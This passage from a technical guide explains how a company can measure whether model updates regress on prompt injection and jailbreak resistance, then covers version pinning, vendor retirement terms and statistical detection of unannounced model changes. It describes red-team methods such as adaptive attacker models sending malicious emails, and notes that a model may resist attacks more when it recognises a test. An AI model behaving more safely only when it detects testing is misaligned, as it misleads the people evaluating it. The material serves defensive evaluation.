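A small test can easily miss a real regression. Statisticians call the chance of detecting a given change the test's power, and commonly aim for 80%. They also commonly accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. With those two choices, detecting a change in attack success from $p_1$ to $p_2$ takes roughly this many independent attempts on each version:

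$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Because the difference is squared in the denominator, detecting a small change takes a much larger sample. In the table, the first row uses the overall rates that Franco measured for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The last row uses a different test, which the next part explains.

| Aim of the test | Attempts per version |
|---|---|
| Detect a rise from 2.72% to 8.19% | about 270 |
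| Detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% | about 4,700 |
| Detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| Show that a version is at most one point worse, when both truly fail 3% of the time | about 3,600 |

Many published tests are smaller than this. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of private data leaking through AI agents that operate computers, calculated that its main test of 117 cases could reliably detect only differences of 11.7 percentage points or more. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, has only a 23% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

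A version with a perfect score can still fail some of the time, and a buyer can estimate an upper bound on how often. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper bound of about $3/n$, so 300 attempts with no failures give a bound near 1%. If the true rate is 0.1%, 520 attempts will produce no failures 59% of the time.

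### Why "no significant difference" is not "no worse"

Suppose 3 of 100 attacks succeed against the old version and 8 of 100 against the new one. A standard test finds no significant difference, because chance alone could produce the gap. But the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about 1 percentage point better to 11 percentage points worse. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) notes that such a result may mean either that the versions are equivalent or that the test was too small. A buyer who accepts every version without a significant difference could therefore accept a much more vulnerable one because the test was too small to detect the change.

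A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the new version is unacceptably worse, and the data have to rule that out. In the notation of *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026), the buyer fixes a margin $\Delta$ in advance. If $d$ is the measured rise in attack success and $\mathrm{SE}$ its standard error, the new version passes when

$$d+1.645\,\mathrm{SE}<\Delta$$

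The left side is the largest rise that remains plausible at a one-sided 5% level. With 3,600 attempts per version and a true rate of 3% for both, $1.645\,\mathrm{SE}$ is about 0.66 points. With a one-point margin, a new version passes if it scores the same as the old one but fails if it scores half a point worse. Halving the margin quadruples the attempts needed per version to about 14,400.

Published examples use much wider margins. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used 635 paired cases to test whether cheaper models could match stronger ones at turning written rules into workflows. One set-up was equivalent to GPT-5.2 within five points, but to Opus 4.6 only within seven. Each model ran only once per case, so these results do not account for randomness in its answers. A five-point difference in workflow quality may be tolerable, but few companies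 would accept five more hijackings per hundred malicious emails.

A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models on puzzles in English and Korean and found a detectable gap between the languages for four models. None of the gaps exceeded 4.8 points, so all four passed a ten-point equivalence test.

### Repeats of one prompt are not independent

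Sending 60 malicious emails five times each gives 300 attempts, but much less information than 300 different emails. An email that fails once is likely to fail again, for the same reason. If $m$ is the number of repeats and $\rho$ the correlation between them, $n$ attempts are worth roughly

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 attempts are worth about 100. If repeats always agree, they are worth only 60, and a clean result leaves an upper bound near 5% instead of 1%.

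Rewordings of one attack have the same problem. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts from each template and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample size is about 71% smaller than the number of prompts. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library for comparing models, can group related attempts. According to its documentation paper, the correct standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the formulas for calculating them.

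Repeats are still useful, because an attack that works one time in 20 will usually fail on a single try. They answer a narrower question, though. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency, separates performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. For $k$ different attacks with $m$ tries each, the squared standard error for the wider population is

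$$\frac{1}{k}\left(\sigma_B^2+\frac{\sigma_W^2}{m}\right)$$

where $\sigma_B^2$ is the variation between attacks and $\sigma_W^2$ the variation between tries of the same attack. More tries shrink only the second term. To reduce the first, the buyer has to find more attacks.

Reports should therefore state what they counted. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which Kaur uses as an example, described a test of 328 harmful prompts with five answers each. Four prompts drew at least one answer that the judge rated worse than a refusal. Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 answers received that rating, so readers cannot calculate the rate per answer.

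### Testing many categories

A company that tries 11 kinds of attack in five languages makes 55 comparisons. If nothing has changed and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the company can expect about three false alarms. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one is 94%.

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared all 21 pairs of seven models, with 250 attempts per model, and found significant differences in 14 pairs. It did not correct for the number of comparisons. Chance alone would produce about one such result, so most of the differences are probably real, but readers cannot tell which ones are due to chance.

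One remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by 55, which demands much stronger evidence in each category. The test that needed 270 attempts per version then needs about 590. Another remedy, which takes fewer attempts, is to retest only the flagged categories with new attacks. This cuts the expected number of false alarms per update from about three to 0.14, or about one every seven updates. The second round should be larger than the first, because a real regression now has to be detected in both rounds.

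A safe update with an 80% chance of passing each of 55 non-inferiority tests will almost never pass them all. Raising the chance of passing all 55 to 80% would take about 10,700 attempts per category instead of 3,600. The email company would do better to reserve non-inferiority tests for a few attacks that could do serious damage, and use smaller tests to look for large changes in the other categories.

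### Negative flips and paired comparison

A negative flip is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. Counting flips makes better use of the data than comparing two averages, because the buyer runs the same attacks on both versions.

Suppose the company sends the same 1,000 malicious emails to each version, and 30 succeed against the old version and 45 against the new one. If the results are treated as separate samples, the difference is not statistically significant. But if 25 of the emails succeed against both versions, then 20 succeed only against the new version and 5 only against the old. If the versions were equally secure, the 25 emails that succeed against only one version should split about evenly, and chance would produce a split at least this lopsided only about once in 250 tests.

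Some flips happen by chance. An attack that works half the time on both versions has a one-in-four chance of appearing as a negative flip when the buyer runs it once on each. The buyer should rerun the flipped cases before investigating them, and compare the number of flips with the number in the null test. Abbas and colleagues suggest tracking how often the type of outcome changes, for example from refusing to acting. A change may be an improvement, so this figure only identifies cases to inspect. It also misses harmful changes in wording that leave the type of outcome the same.

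Testing would be cheaper if the buyer could predict which cases will flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines possible signals of these flips in six updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Some signals measured the new model's confidence, and others measured how much its probabilities had moved from the old model's.

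Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions. Among those the old model had answered correctly, it ranked a random flip as riskier than a random non-flip about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a buyer often does not know which old answers were correct. When Sheng and Lu included all the questions, the figure fell to about 61%. Changes in probability helped more often with code, and no signal was best for every task or update.

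They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, which gave a clear overall gain, of 1.8 percentage points, in one of the three cases they describe. Most of the signals require access to a model's internal numbers, which hosted services do not provide, and the study did not include attacks. Ma and colleagues had found that 64% of new errors occurred where the model gave the same label in all 20 repeated runs, so a buyer cannot safely test only the cases where the model's labels vary.

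### Judging the answers

Where possible, a program should decide whether an attack succeeded. The email company can put a made-up password in the test mailbox and check whether it appears in an outgoing message. Jailbreaks and bad advice usually need a human or model judge. If the judge catches a share $h$ of the successful attacks and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the failed ones, a true success rate $\alpha$ appears as

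$$h\alpha+f(1-\alpha)$$

When attacks rarely succeed, a judge's false flags can outnumber the successes it misses. For example, attacks might succeed 3% of the time on both versions, with a judge that catches 90% of successes. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of the old version's harmless answers and 4% of the new version's, the measured rates are 4.6% and 6.6%, a two-point regression caused entirely by the judge's errors. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for harm but seldom made that mistake with other models.

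Checking the judge against human verdicts, as NAAIMES also advises, requires a large sample when the margin is narrow. With 200 harmless answers, a 2% false-flag rate can be estimated only to within about two percentage points. Having people read every flagged answer, without knowing which version produced it, is more efficient. In the example above, with 3,600 attempts per version, that means reading about 400 answers. The reviewers should also read some unflagged answers to find harmful ones the judge missed.

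### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

The main objection to regression tests is that they replay old attacks, while real attackers change theirs. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports this objection. Radware's ZombieAgent attack worked after OpenAI had patched ShadowLeak. In Franco's tests of Fable 5, fixed templates almost never succeeded, while an attacker that revised its requests succeeded on about 5% of them.

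Repeating the same tests does not by itself show how a model will handle attacks from a different source. A clean score on one set of attacks puts a limit on how often similar attacks succeed, but as Kaur notes, it puts no limit on attacks from a different source unless something links the two.

The buyer can generate fresh attacks for every version. An attacking model writes a malicious email, sees what the assistant does, and revises the email until it succeeds or uses up its tries. The buyer runs this process separately against each version, with the same attacking model, instructions and number of tries. The buyer also needs to rerun it against the old version, because that version's earlier scores came from older attacks.

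Saving every email that succeeded against the old version and trying those on the new one makes almost any update look safer. An email that works one time in five may enter the collection because of a single success, and it will then fail four times in five even against the same old version. The null test would expose the error, since the old version would appear to have improved on itself.

The choice of attacker also affects the result. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) ran 400 automated break-in attempts against an unchanged system. The Claude model it used gave up in 29% of its runs, Gemini in 8% and GPT-4o-mini in none. If the attacker or the judge is a hosted model, an update to it can be mistaken for a change in the system under test, so the buyer should pin the versions of both.

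Adaptive tests also have to be counted differently, because an attacker that sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has made only one independent attempt. Kaur calls the whole sequence a campaign and shows why its success rate alone does not measure its value. If a campaign breaks 90% of weak models and 10% of strong ones, it is nine times as likely to fail against a strong model as against a weak one. If it breaks 90% of weak models and 85% of strong ones, that ratio is only 1.5, so a failure is much weaker evidence that the model is strong. Kaur chose these numbers for illustration, and a buyer would have to estimate its own using weak and strong reference models.

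Comparing two versions still takes many campaigns, about 90 against each to detect a rise in success rate from 50% to 70%. Automated attackers may also miss what a determined person would find, and neither fixed nor adaptive tests will reveal a backdoor unless one happens to include its trigger.

The objection is therefore a reason to add fresh attacks while keeping the fixed ones. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on both a fixed set and a new one. The fixed set can catch an old weakness that returns, as may have happened in GPT-5.4, according to a small test by Adversa. It also gives results the buyer can compare from year to year.

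### Models that recognise tests, vendors' rules and cost

A model may behave more safely when something in the input suggests a test. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time on both versions in real use, but the new version recognises half the tests and resists all of those. The buyer then measures a 5% success rate, an improvement that real users will not get. According to NAAIMES, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers have not yet settled on a way to measure this. The email company can reduce the risk by placing its attacks among realistic messages and avoiding addresses such as "test@example.com".

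Thousands of jailbreak attempts from one account may look like abuse to the vendor. Its filters may block the attempts or send them to another model, and its terms may forbid them. The buyer should ask for written permission before starting and record every blocked or rerouted request separately. Prompt-injection tests can avoid much of this problem, because an email that asks for a made-up password contains nothing harmful.

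The cost depends mainly on the kind of test. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens and 1,000 tokens per request, 3,600 attempts on each of two versions would cost $72. An agent that uses 50,000 tokens per attempt would raise that to $3,600, not counting the attacker or the judge. Human review can easily cost more than the single-message tests. Alteron has a quick mode that samples a few cases and a full mode for releases, and a buyer could do the same. NAAIMES recommends a small trial first, to find mistakes before paying for the full run.

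### Adopt, delay or add a safeguard

If the non-inferiority test shows that the largest plausible rise is below the margin, and the fixed ceiling holds, the company can adopt the new version. If even the smallest plausible rise is above the margin, the company should delay or add protection. A result in between is inconclusive, and the company should run more attempts. It should fix the number of extra attempts in advance and adjust the threshold for the second look, because a buyer who keeps testing until a version passes will eventually accept some bad ones.

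The buyer can delay an update only if it can stay on the old version, and that version may have a vulnerability that the update repairs. If the new version resists jailbreaks better but follows more injected instructions, the email company might adopt it and require an employee to approve every message to an outside address. It should then repeat the attacks with the approval step in place. The step may stop stolen data from leaving by email, but it would not stop the model from following an injected instruction to delete messages or forward them to another employee.

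## Version pinning

The email company can compare an old version with a new one only while the vendor still serves both. If it pins the old version by requesting a named snapshot, it can try a new one for weeks before relying on it. Its old test results remain a useful baseline because the pinned version's weights haven't changed. If the new version has problems, the company can go back by changing the model name.

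### Snapshots and aliases

A buyer who requests an alias gets whichever snapshot the vendor has currently assigned to it. On October 7, 2026, OpenAI changed which model chat-latest, its alias for the newest model in paid versions of ChatGPT, points to, and recommended its GPT-6 models for production use.

An alias may switch to a new model without warning. Google pointed gemini-flash-latest at Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19, 2026, the day it released the finished version, according to a copy of its changelog on Tech Dev Notes (2026). Customers using the alias could not test that version first. In 2025, Anthropic typically moved its "-latest" aliases within a week of a release, and it advised customers to use dated snapshots in production.

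A buyer cannot always tell from a model's name whether it is a snapshot or an alias. In a list of aliases that Google published in 2026, gemini-2.0-flash points to the snapshot gemini-2.0-flash-001, but gemini-2.5-pro points to itself. A buyer cannot tell from the list whether gemini-2.5-pro would point to a revised version if Google released one.

### The complaint about Anthropic's undated names

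Anthropic used to put a date in each snapshot's name, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and offered the shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias. It dropped the dates with the 4.6 generation, so Sonnet 4.6 is claude-sonnet-4-6. In May 2026, a user on the programmers' forum Hacker News complained that customers could no longer fix a version. MindTickleBytes' *Yesterday's AI vs. Today's AI?*, an AI-written retelling, concluded that Anthropic could now change a model at will under the same name.

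Anthropic says the undated name claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot, and calls the opposite belief a common misconception. The company says it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing name, and gives any updated version a new name. If Anthropic keeps that promise, claude-sonnet-4-6 is pinned as firmly as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 was.

The complaint was wrong about Anthropic's policy, but the confusion is understandable. The names claude-sonnet-4-5 and claude-sonnet-4-6 look alike, though only the first is an alias, and Anthropic had taught its customers to trust dated names. OpenAI appears to be dropping dates too. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on its developer forum, a developer lists gpt-5.6 as an alias for the undated gpt-5.6-sol, while GPT-5.5 still has a dated snapshot. A name, dated or not, doesn't prove that the vendor is following its policy, so a buyer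 who wants evidence of that has to check the model's behaviour from outside.

MindTickleBytes also cites a bug report that Claude Code, used through Google's or Amazon's cloud, ran some helper agents on Sonnet 4.5 after the user had chosen Sonnet 4.6. Pinning cannot prevent this, because the tool itself would have requested the wrong model. A company that reaches a model through someone else's program should log the model name that the program sends.

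### What can change behind a pinned name

Anthropic's promise does not cover updates to the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic. Anthropic warns that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour, and that they are the most likely explanation when a previously stable model starts to behave differently. Some differences are larger, as in August 2025, when Anthropic's models gave faulty answers. Anthropic also does not define the "configuration" that it promises not to change, so a buyer cannot tell exactly which parts will stay the same.

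A planned change of this kind came on November 3, 2026, when Anthropic began adding a hidden watermark to text from Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, both already months old, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that when several next words would serve equally well, the choice normally depends on a random number. With the watermark, it depends instead on a secret key and the few preceding words, which leaves a statistical pattern that anyone with the key can detect. Anthropic added the watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act. It now covers models as old as Opus 3, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

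The weights did not change, so Anthropic kept its promise, and its internal tests found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of the text. But the way a pinned model chooses its words did change, which could matter to a buyer who runs the same attack many times. If the key and the preceding words determine a choice, two runs that begin alike may be more likely to continue alike, and repeated runs would provide less information. This effect is inferred from Anthropic's simplified description and has not been measured, but it is a reason to run the null test again after such a change.

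The request format has its own version, which Microsoft advises customers to treat separately from the model's. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the format it released on October 21, 2026. New releases of its programming libraries use that format by default, so if a company pins its model but lets its libraries update automatically, its requests may fail.

### Retirement, notice and automatic upgrades

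A pin lasts only until the vendor retires the snapshot. The cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to the number offered, according to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, so vendors withdraw old ones.

The table compares the terms in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* with those published by OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The last row, from AWS's *Model lifecycle*, covers Bedrock, Amazon's service for selling other companies' models.

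| Service | What stays fixed | Notice before retirement | Automatic upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weights and configuration | At least 60 days | Only for older models' aliases |
| OpenAI | Retirement policy covers notice only | 6 months for most models, 3 for specialised variants, sometimes 2 weeks for previews | Only for aliases |
| Google Cloud | Policy defines "stable" models but does not mention weights | No minimum stated | Only for aliases |
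| Microsoft Azure | Weights and request format | At least 60 days, with the date set at launch | Yes for standard deployments, unless the customer opts out |
| Amazon Bedrock | Lifecycle policy covers dates only | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | No |

Microsoft goes further than Anthropic and states that security patches to the software running a model "don't affect outputs". Most answers may well stay the same after such a patch, but tiny numerical differences can change which words a model produces, so a buyer should test this claim before relying on it.

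OpenAI and Microsoft can both retire a model sooner for security or compliance reasons. The vendors' own tables also show some models retired with less notice than promised. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. That is three months' notice instead of the six it promises for generally available models, and OpenAI gives no reason in its table. On Bedrock, Claude 3 Haiku entered its notice period in Mumbai, Singapore and Seoul on October 10, 2026, and became unavailable on November 13, although AWS promises at least six months in *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. Amazon may have counted from March, when the notice period began in other regions.

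In 2025, Anthropic gave about six months' notice of Opus 3's retirement, but every notice since December 2025 has been 60 to 62 days. Buyers can plan better around the earliest retirement date that Anthropic publishes for each active model, usually a year after launch.

The same model can last longer on one service than on another. Sonnet 4.5 stopped working on Anthropic's API on November 30, 2026, but Bedrock will keep it until April 8, 2027, possibly at a higher price from January. According to a forum post, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, one of Google's services listed October 20, 2026 for that model while another had announced no date. Preview models are the least dependable. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, a thread on Google's forum, Vu_Thanh_Tung asked about pinning one and was told that customers would get at least two weeks' notice and that companies should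 consider stable models.

A buyer can also lose access to a model that the vendor still serves. Once a Bedrock model's notice period begins, AWS may lock out customers who have not used the model for 15 days. In September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before, though it had not scheduled the models for retirement. Azure closes a model to new customers a year after launch and counts each subscription separately, so a company that opened a new subscription for security tests could not run the old version there.

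Azure is the only one of the five that automatically replaces pinned versions. Customers with standard deployments choose one of three settings: upgrade when Microsoft names a new default version, with at least two weeks' notice; upgrade only when the current version retires; or never upgrade, in which case the application stops working on the retirement date. When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o on March 31, 2026, it moved standard deployments to GPT-5.1, which had not previously been available in that deployment type, so customers could have tested it beforehand only through another type. For an assistant that can send email, stopping is usually safer than upgrading automatically, because an upgrade could leave it running on a model that the company has never tested with attacks.

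### Whether to delay an update

Some people argue that buyers should take every update immediately, because attacks accumulate against a model that never changes. A jailbreak that works on a frozen snapshot keeps working, and anyone who reads about it can use it. The best evidence is Chen and colleagues' finding that a public jailbreak worked far less often on GPT-4's June 2023 snapshot than on the March one, so customers who stayed on the March snapshot remained exposed to it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page and Anthropic's equivalent both define a "legacy" model as one that no longer receives updates. In May 2026, Anthropic also warned that deprecated models were "likely to be less reliable than active models".

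Vendors have a commercial reason to give this advice, because each customer who moves to a newer model makes the old one easier to shut down. Their guidance is also mixed. Anthropic tells customers to test replacements well before the retirement date, but also to adopt them as soon as possible.

Others think an untested change is riskier. They can point to the versions of GPT-4 and Fable that were easier to jailbreak than their predecessors. Google says that switching quickly at the retirement date is riskier than following its full migration procedure. Faults can also go unnoticed at first, because a replacement model can drop data fields or call tools in a different order while error rates stay flat (baeke.info, 2026, summarizing Microsoft's migration process).

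Waiting to update has some value even without tests, because other customers may find the obvious faults first, as they did with GPT-4o's sycophancy. But they are unlikely to notice a small drop in resistance to prompt injection, so a buyer who delays without testing mostly just stays on the old version longer.

The disagreement comes down to quantities that a buyer can at least estimate. Suppose that testing takes $d$ months, during which the old version suffers $h$ more successful attacks a month than a sound new version would. Let $r$ be the probability that the update contains a serious regression, $c$ the chance that the tests catch it, $H$ the number of extra successful attacks a month it would cause, and $T$ the number of months it would otherwise go unnoticed. Testing first prevents more attacks than it allows if

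$$d\,h < r\,c\,H\,T$$

With two weeks of testing and $h=50$, the delay allows 25 successful attacks. If $r=0.1$, $c=0.6$, $H=500$ and $T=3$, testing prevents 90 on average, so the company should test first. If attackers are already exploiting a public hole and $h=500$, the delay allows 250, so the company should update at once. These numbers are invented. For hosted models, $r$ is the hardest to estimate because vendors do not publish how many of their updates go wrong.

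A vendor can make it safer to delay an update by adding a filter around the pinned weights, as Anthropic did when it trained a new classifier for Fable 5. The filter protects customers from a new attack without changing the weights. However, it does change the service, so earlier test results no longer apply, and harmless requests that used to work may start failing on a day the customer did not choose. A filter also protects mainly against the attacks it was trained to catch, and a buyer cannot assume that the vendor will keep building new filters for a legacy model.

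For most retrained versions, then, it is better to test first and set a deadline. The exception is an update that fixes a vulnerability attackers are already exploiting, if that vulnerability affects the buyer's application.

### Moving in stages

Suppose the email assistant runs on Opus 4.5. Anthropic released the recommended replacement, Opus 5.5, on September 22, 2026. On November 23, it announced that it would withdraw Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027. A company that waited for the announcement to start work on the switch has 60 days, including the year-end holidays, instead of the four months it would have had by starting at the release.

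The company first runs its regression tests on both versions, away from real users. Microsoft Tech Community, a site for users of Microsoft's products, recommends completing such tests before moving any traffic to the new version. The company should save every prompt, answer and score in its own files, because it cannot rerun the old version after January and the vendor's test tools may also shut down. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its evaluation dashboard to shut down on November 30, 2026.

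The two versions may not accept the same settings. For example, Opus 5.5 rejects any temperature other than the default. If the assistant has been running Opus 4.5 at temperature zero, a direct comparison would mix the effect of the new weights with the effect of the new temperature. Also testing Opus 4.5 at the default temperature would separate the two effects.

Next, the company sends a copy of its real traffic to the new snapshot and compares the two versions' answers. Users still see only the old version's answers. Real mail contains languages, file types and odd requests that no test collection includes. The new version must work with simulated tools, or it could send a second reply to every message. The company also has to check the vendor's data terms before copying anything. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5.2 for 30 days, for example, so a company that has promised its customers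 zero retention could not normally copy their mail to that model.

The new version then answers a small share of real users in what is called a canary release. This works well for finding crashes and complaints but is slow to reveal security regressions. Suppose 10,000 malicious emails arrive each month, and 3% succeed against the old version while 6% would succeed against the new one. Even with plenty of data on the old version, the company would need to observe roughly 300 to 500 attacks on the new one to detect the difference reliably. With 1% of the traffic, that takes three to five months, longer than Anthropic's notice period. With 10%, it takes 9 to 15 days but allows about 9 to 15 extra hijackings. The company would also have to recognise the malicious emails to count them. The attack tests therefore have to come before the canary release.

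If the canary release goes well, the company moves everyone to the new version and keeps the old one ready until its retirement date. On Bedrock, it should keep sending the old version a few requests to avoid losing access after 15 idle days. It also has to keep the code that builds requests in the old format.

Switching back to an older model does not always restore the earlier system. When a conversation moves from Fable 5.2 to an older model, Anthropic's API drops the reasoning that Fable 5.2 produced, so the older model continues with less context. If an attacker got the new version to save malicious instructions in the assistant's memory, the old version will read them too, so the company has to clear that memory. Changing the model name also does not restore the filters and sampling code that surrounded the old snapshot when the company first tested it.

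On January 22, requests to Opus 4.5 on Anthropic's own platforms will start to fail. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its public models for as long as it exists, but this does not give customers access to them. Researchers can apply to keep using some retired models. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity after a shutdown, and Amazon allows private arrangements with a model's maker. A customer might also find the old snapshot on another cloud with a later retirement date, but would have to test it again there because the serving stack would be different. If a regression in Opus 5.5 is found after January 22 and none of these options is available, the customer will have to choose another model or restrict what its assistant is allowed to do.

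## Detecting unannounced changes from outside

A buyer that pins a model version still has to trust the vendor not to change it, so the buyer may want to check for changes itself. It can send the same prompts at different times and compare the answers. Because answers vary at random, it needs many from each time to tell whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

### Comparing two collections of answers

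Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) turned this comparison into a formal test in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester sends the same prompts to a reference model and the hosted model, and collects several answers to each prompt from both. The reference can be a copy of the model that the tester runs, or the hosted model at an earlier date. If the two models are the same, answers from one should resemble answers from the other about as much as they resemble each other.

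To measure resemblance, the tester lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where they have the same token. Call this count $k$. If $P$ is the distribution of reference answers and $Q$ that of the hosted model's answers, the maximum mean discrepancy between them is

$$\text{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(p,p')]+\mathbb{E}[k(q,q')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p,q)]$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are two reference answers, $q$ and $q'$ are two answers from the hosted model, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many such pairs. The formula adds the average resemblance among reference answers to the average among hosted answers, then subtracts twice the average between the two groups. The result is zero when the distributions are identical, though this way of counting can also give zero for some that differ.

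Two samples from an unchanged model will rarely have a discrepancy of exactly zero, so the tester uses a permutation test to estimate how large a discrepancy chance can produce. The tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new groups, recalculates the discrepancy, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a discrepancy as large as the original one, the tester concludes that the distributions differ.

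In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the prompts were passages from Wikipedia.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, each a Llama model served by one vendor. Meta publishes Llama's weights, so these could serve as the reference. Eleven endpoints differed from it. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Liang, a coauthor, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this conflict of interest.

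*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the same test to unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. The answers that one reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave to mathematics and science questions differed statistically from OpenAI's. The paper warns that passing the test does not certify a service, because the result covers only the samples tested.

### Log probabilities

Small changes to a model are hard to detect from its text alone. A model that prefers "yes" to "no" by 60% to 40%, and later by 58% to 42%, will give much the same answers, but its log probabilities will show the shift. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a very cheap monitor that sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output, with the log probabilities of the most likely candidates.

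These numbers fluctuate even when the vendor changes nothing. A chip processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the group affects the rounding errors in each calculation. Successive requests may also reach different hardware. The monitor therefore averages each token's log probability over several requests. If $\bar a_i$ is the average for token $i$, and $n$ different tokens appear, the test statistic is

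$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{\text{new}}-\bar a_i^{\text{old}}\right|$$

A permutation test then shows whether $S$ is larger than chance would allow.

Chauvin and colleagues tried this on 290 altered versions of five small open models. The monitor could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one example. Overall, it ranked an altered model as more changed than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for Gao's test. Every method had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning because it changed the weights far less.

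They also monitored 189 live endpoints from ten vendors every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected models with public weights, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked some of the vendors about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. The 37 are therefore unconfirmed, and the true number could be higher because the monitor flagged only jumps at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's recent average.

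Few endpoints return log probabilities. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* lists which vendors did so in March 2025. Later that year, Chauvin and colleagues obtained them from 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many vendors. The table combines the two surveys and gives the number of candidates returned for each token.

| Vendor | March 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
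| OpenAI | 20 | 20, on some models |
| DeepSeek | 20 | 20 |
| Nebius | None | 20 |
| xAI | Not listed | 8 |
| Microsoft Azure, Fireworks | Not listed | 5 |
| Google Vertex AI, Hugging Face, Anyscale | 5 | Not reported |
| Together, Cohere | Chosen token only | Not reported |
| Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock, Mistral | None | Not reported |

Access can also change without notice. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, but not from the same models on its own API. Buyers should send a trial request to the exact endpoint they use.

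### Prompts on which two words nearly tie

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, came close to the same sensitivity using text alone. At a temperature of zero, a model picks the most likely token, so a small change in the weights has no visible effect on most prompts. But on a few prompts, which the researchers call border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely, and rounding differences make the answer vary between requests. A slight change in the weights breaks the tie, and one of the two answers stops appearing.

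The effect follows from the formula for choosing between two tokens. If the model gives them scores $z_1$ and $z_2$ and the temperature is $\tau$, the probability of the first is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, widening the gap between the scores from 0 to 0.01 raises this probability from 50% to only 50.2%. At a temperature of 0.001, the same change raises it to more than 99.99%.

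To find border inputs, the tester sends random short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. The tester records 50 baseline answers to each of five border inputs, and every later check sends those five prompts three times each to compare the answers with the baseline. In tests on altered versions of nine open models, the method ranked an altered model as more likely to have changed than an unaltered one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for Gao's test at a similar cost.

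About three-quarters of 131 live endpoints had at least one border input. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. On January 29, 2026, the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B.

The study covered only endpoints that cost at most $0.50 per million tokens, so it is weak evidence about the most expensive models. The method also does not work on some services. Claude Opus 5.5 accepts only the default temperature, and two OpenAI models on Amazon's service did not show the reasoning that contained their first token. Border inputs are specific to a model, so the buyer may have to find new ones after each change.

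### Tests against a local copy

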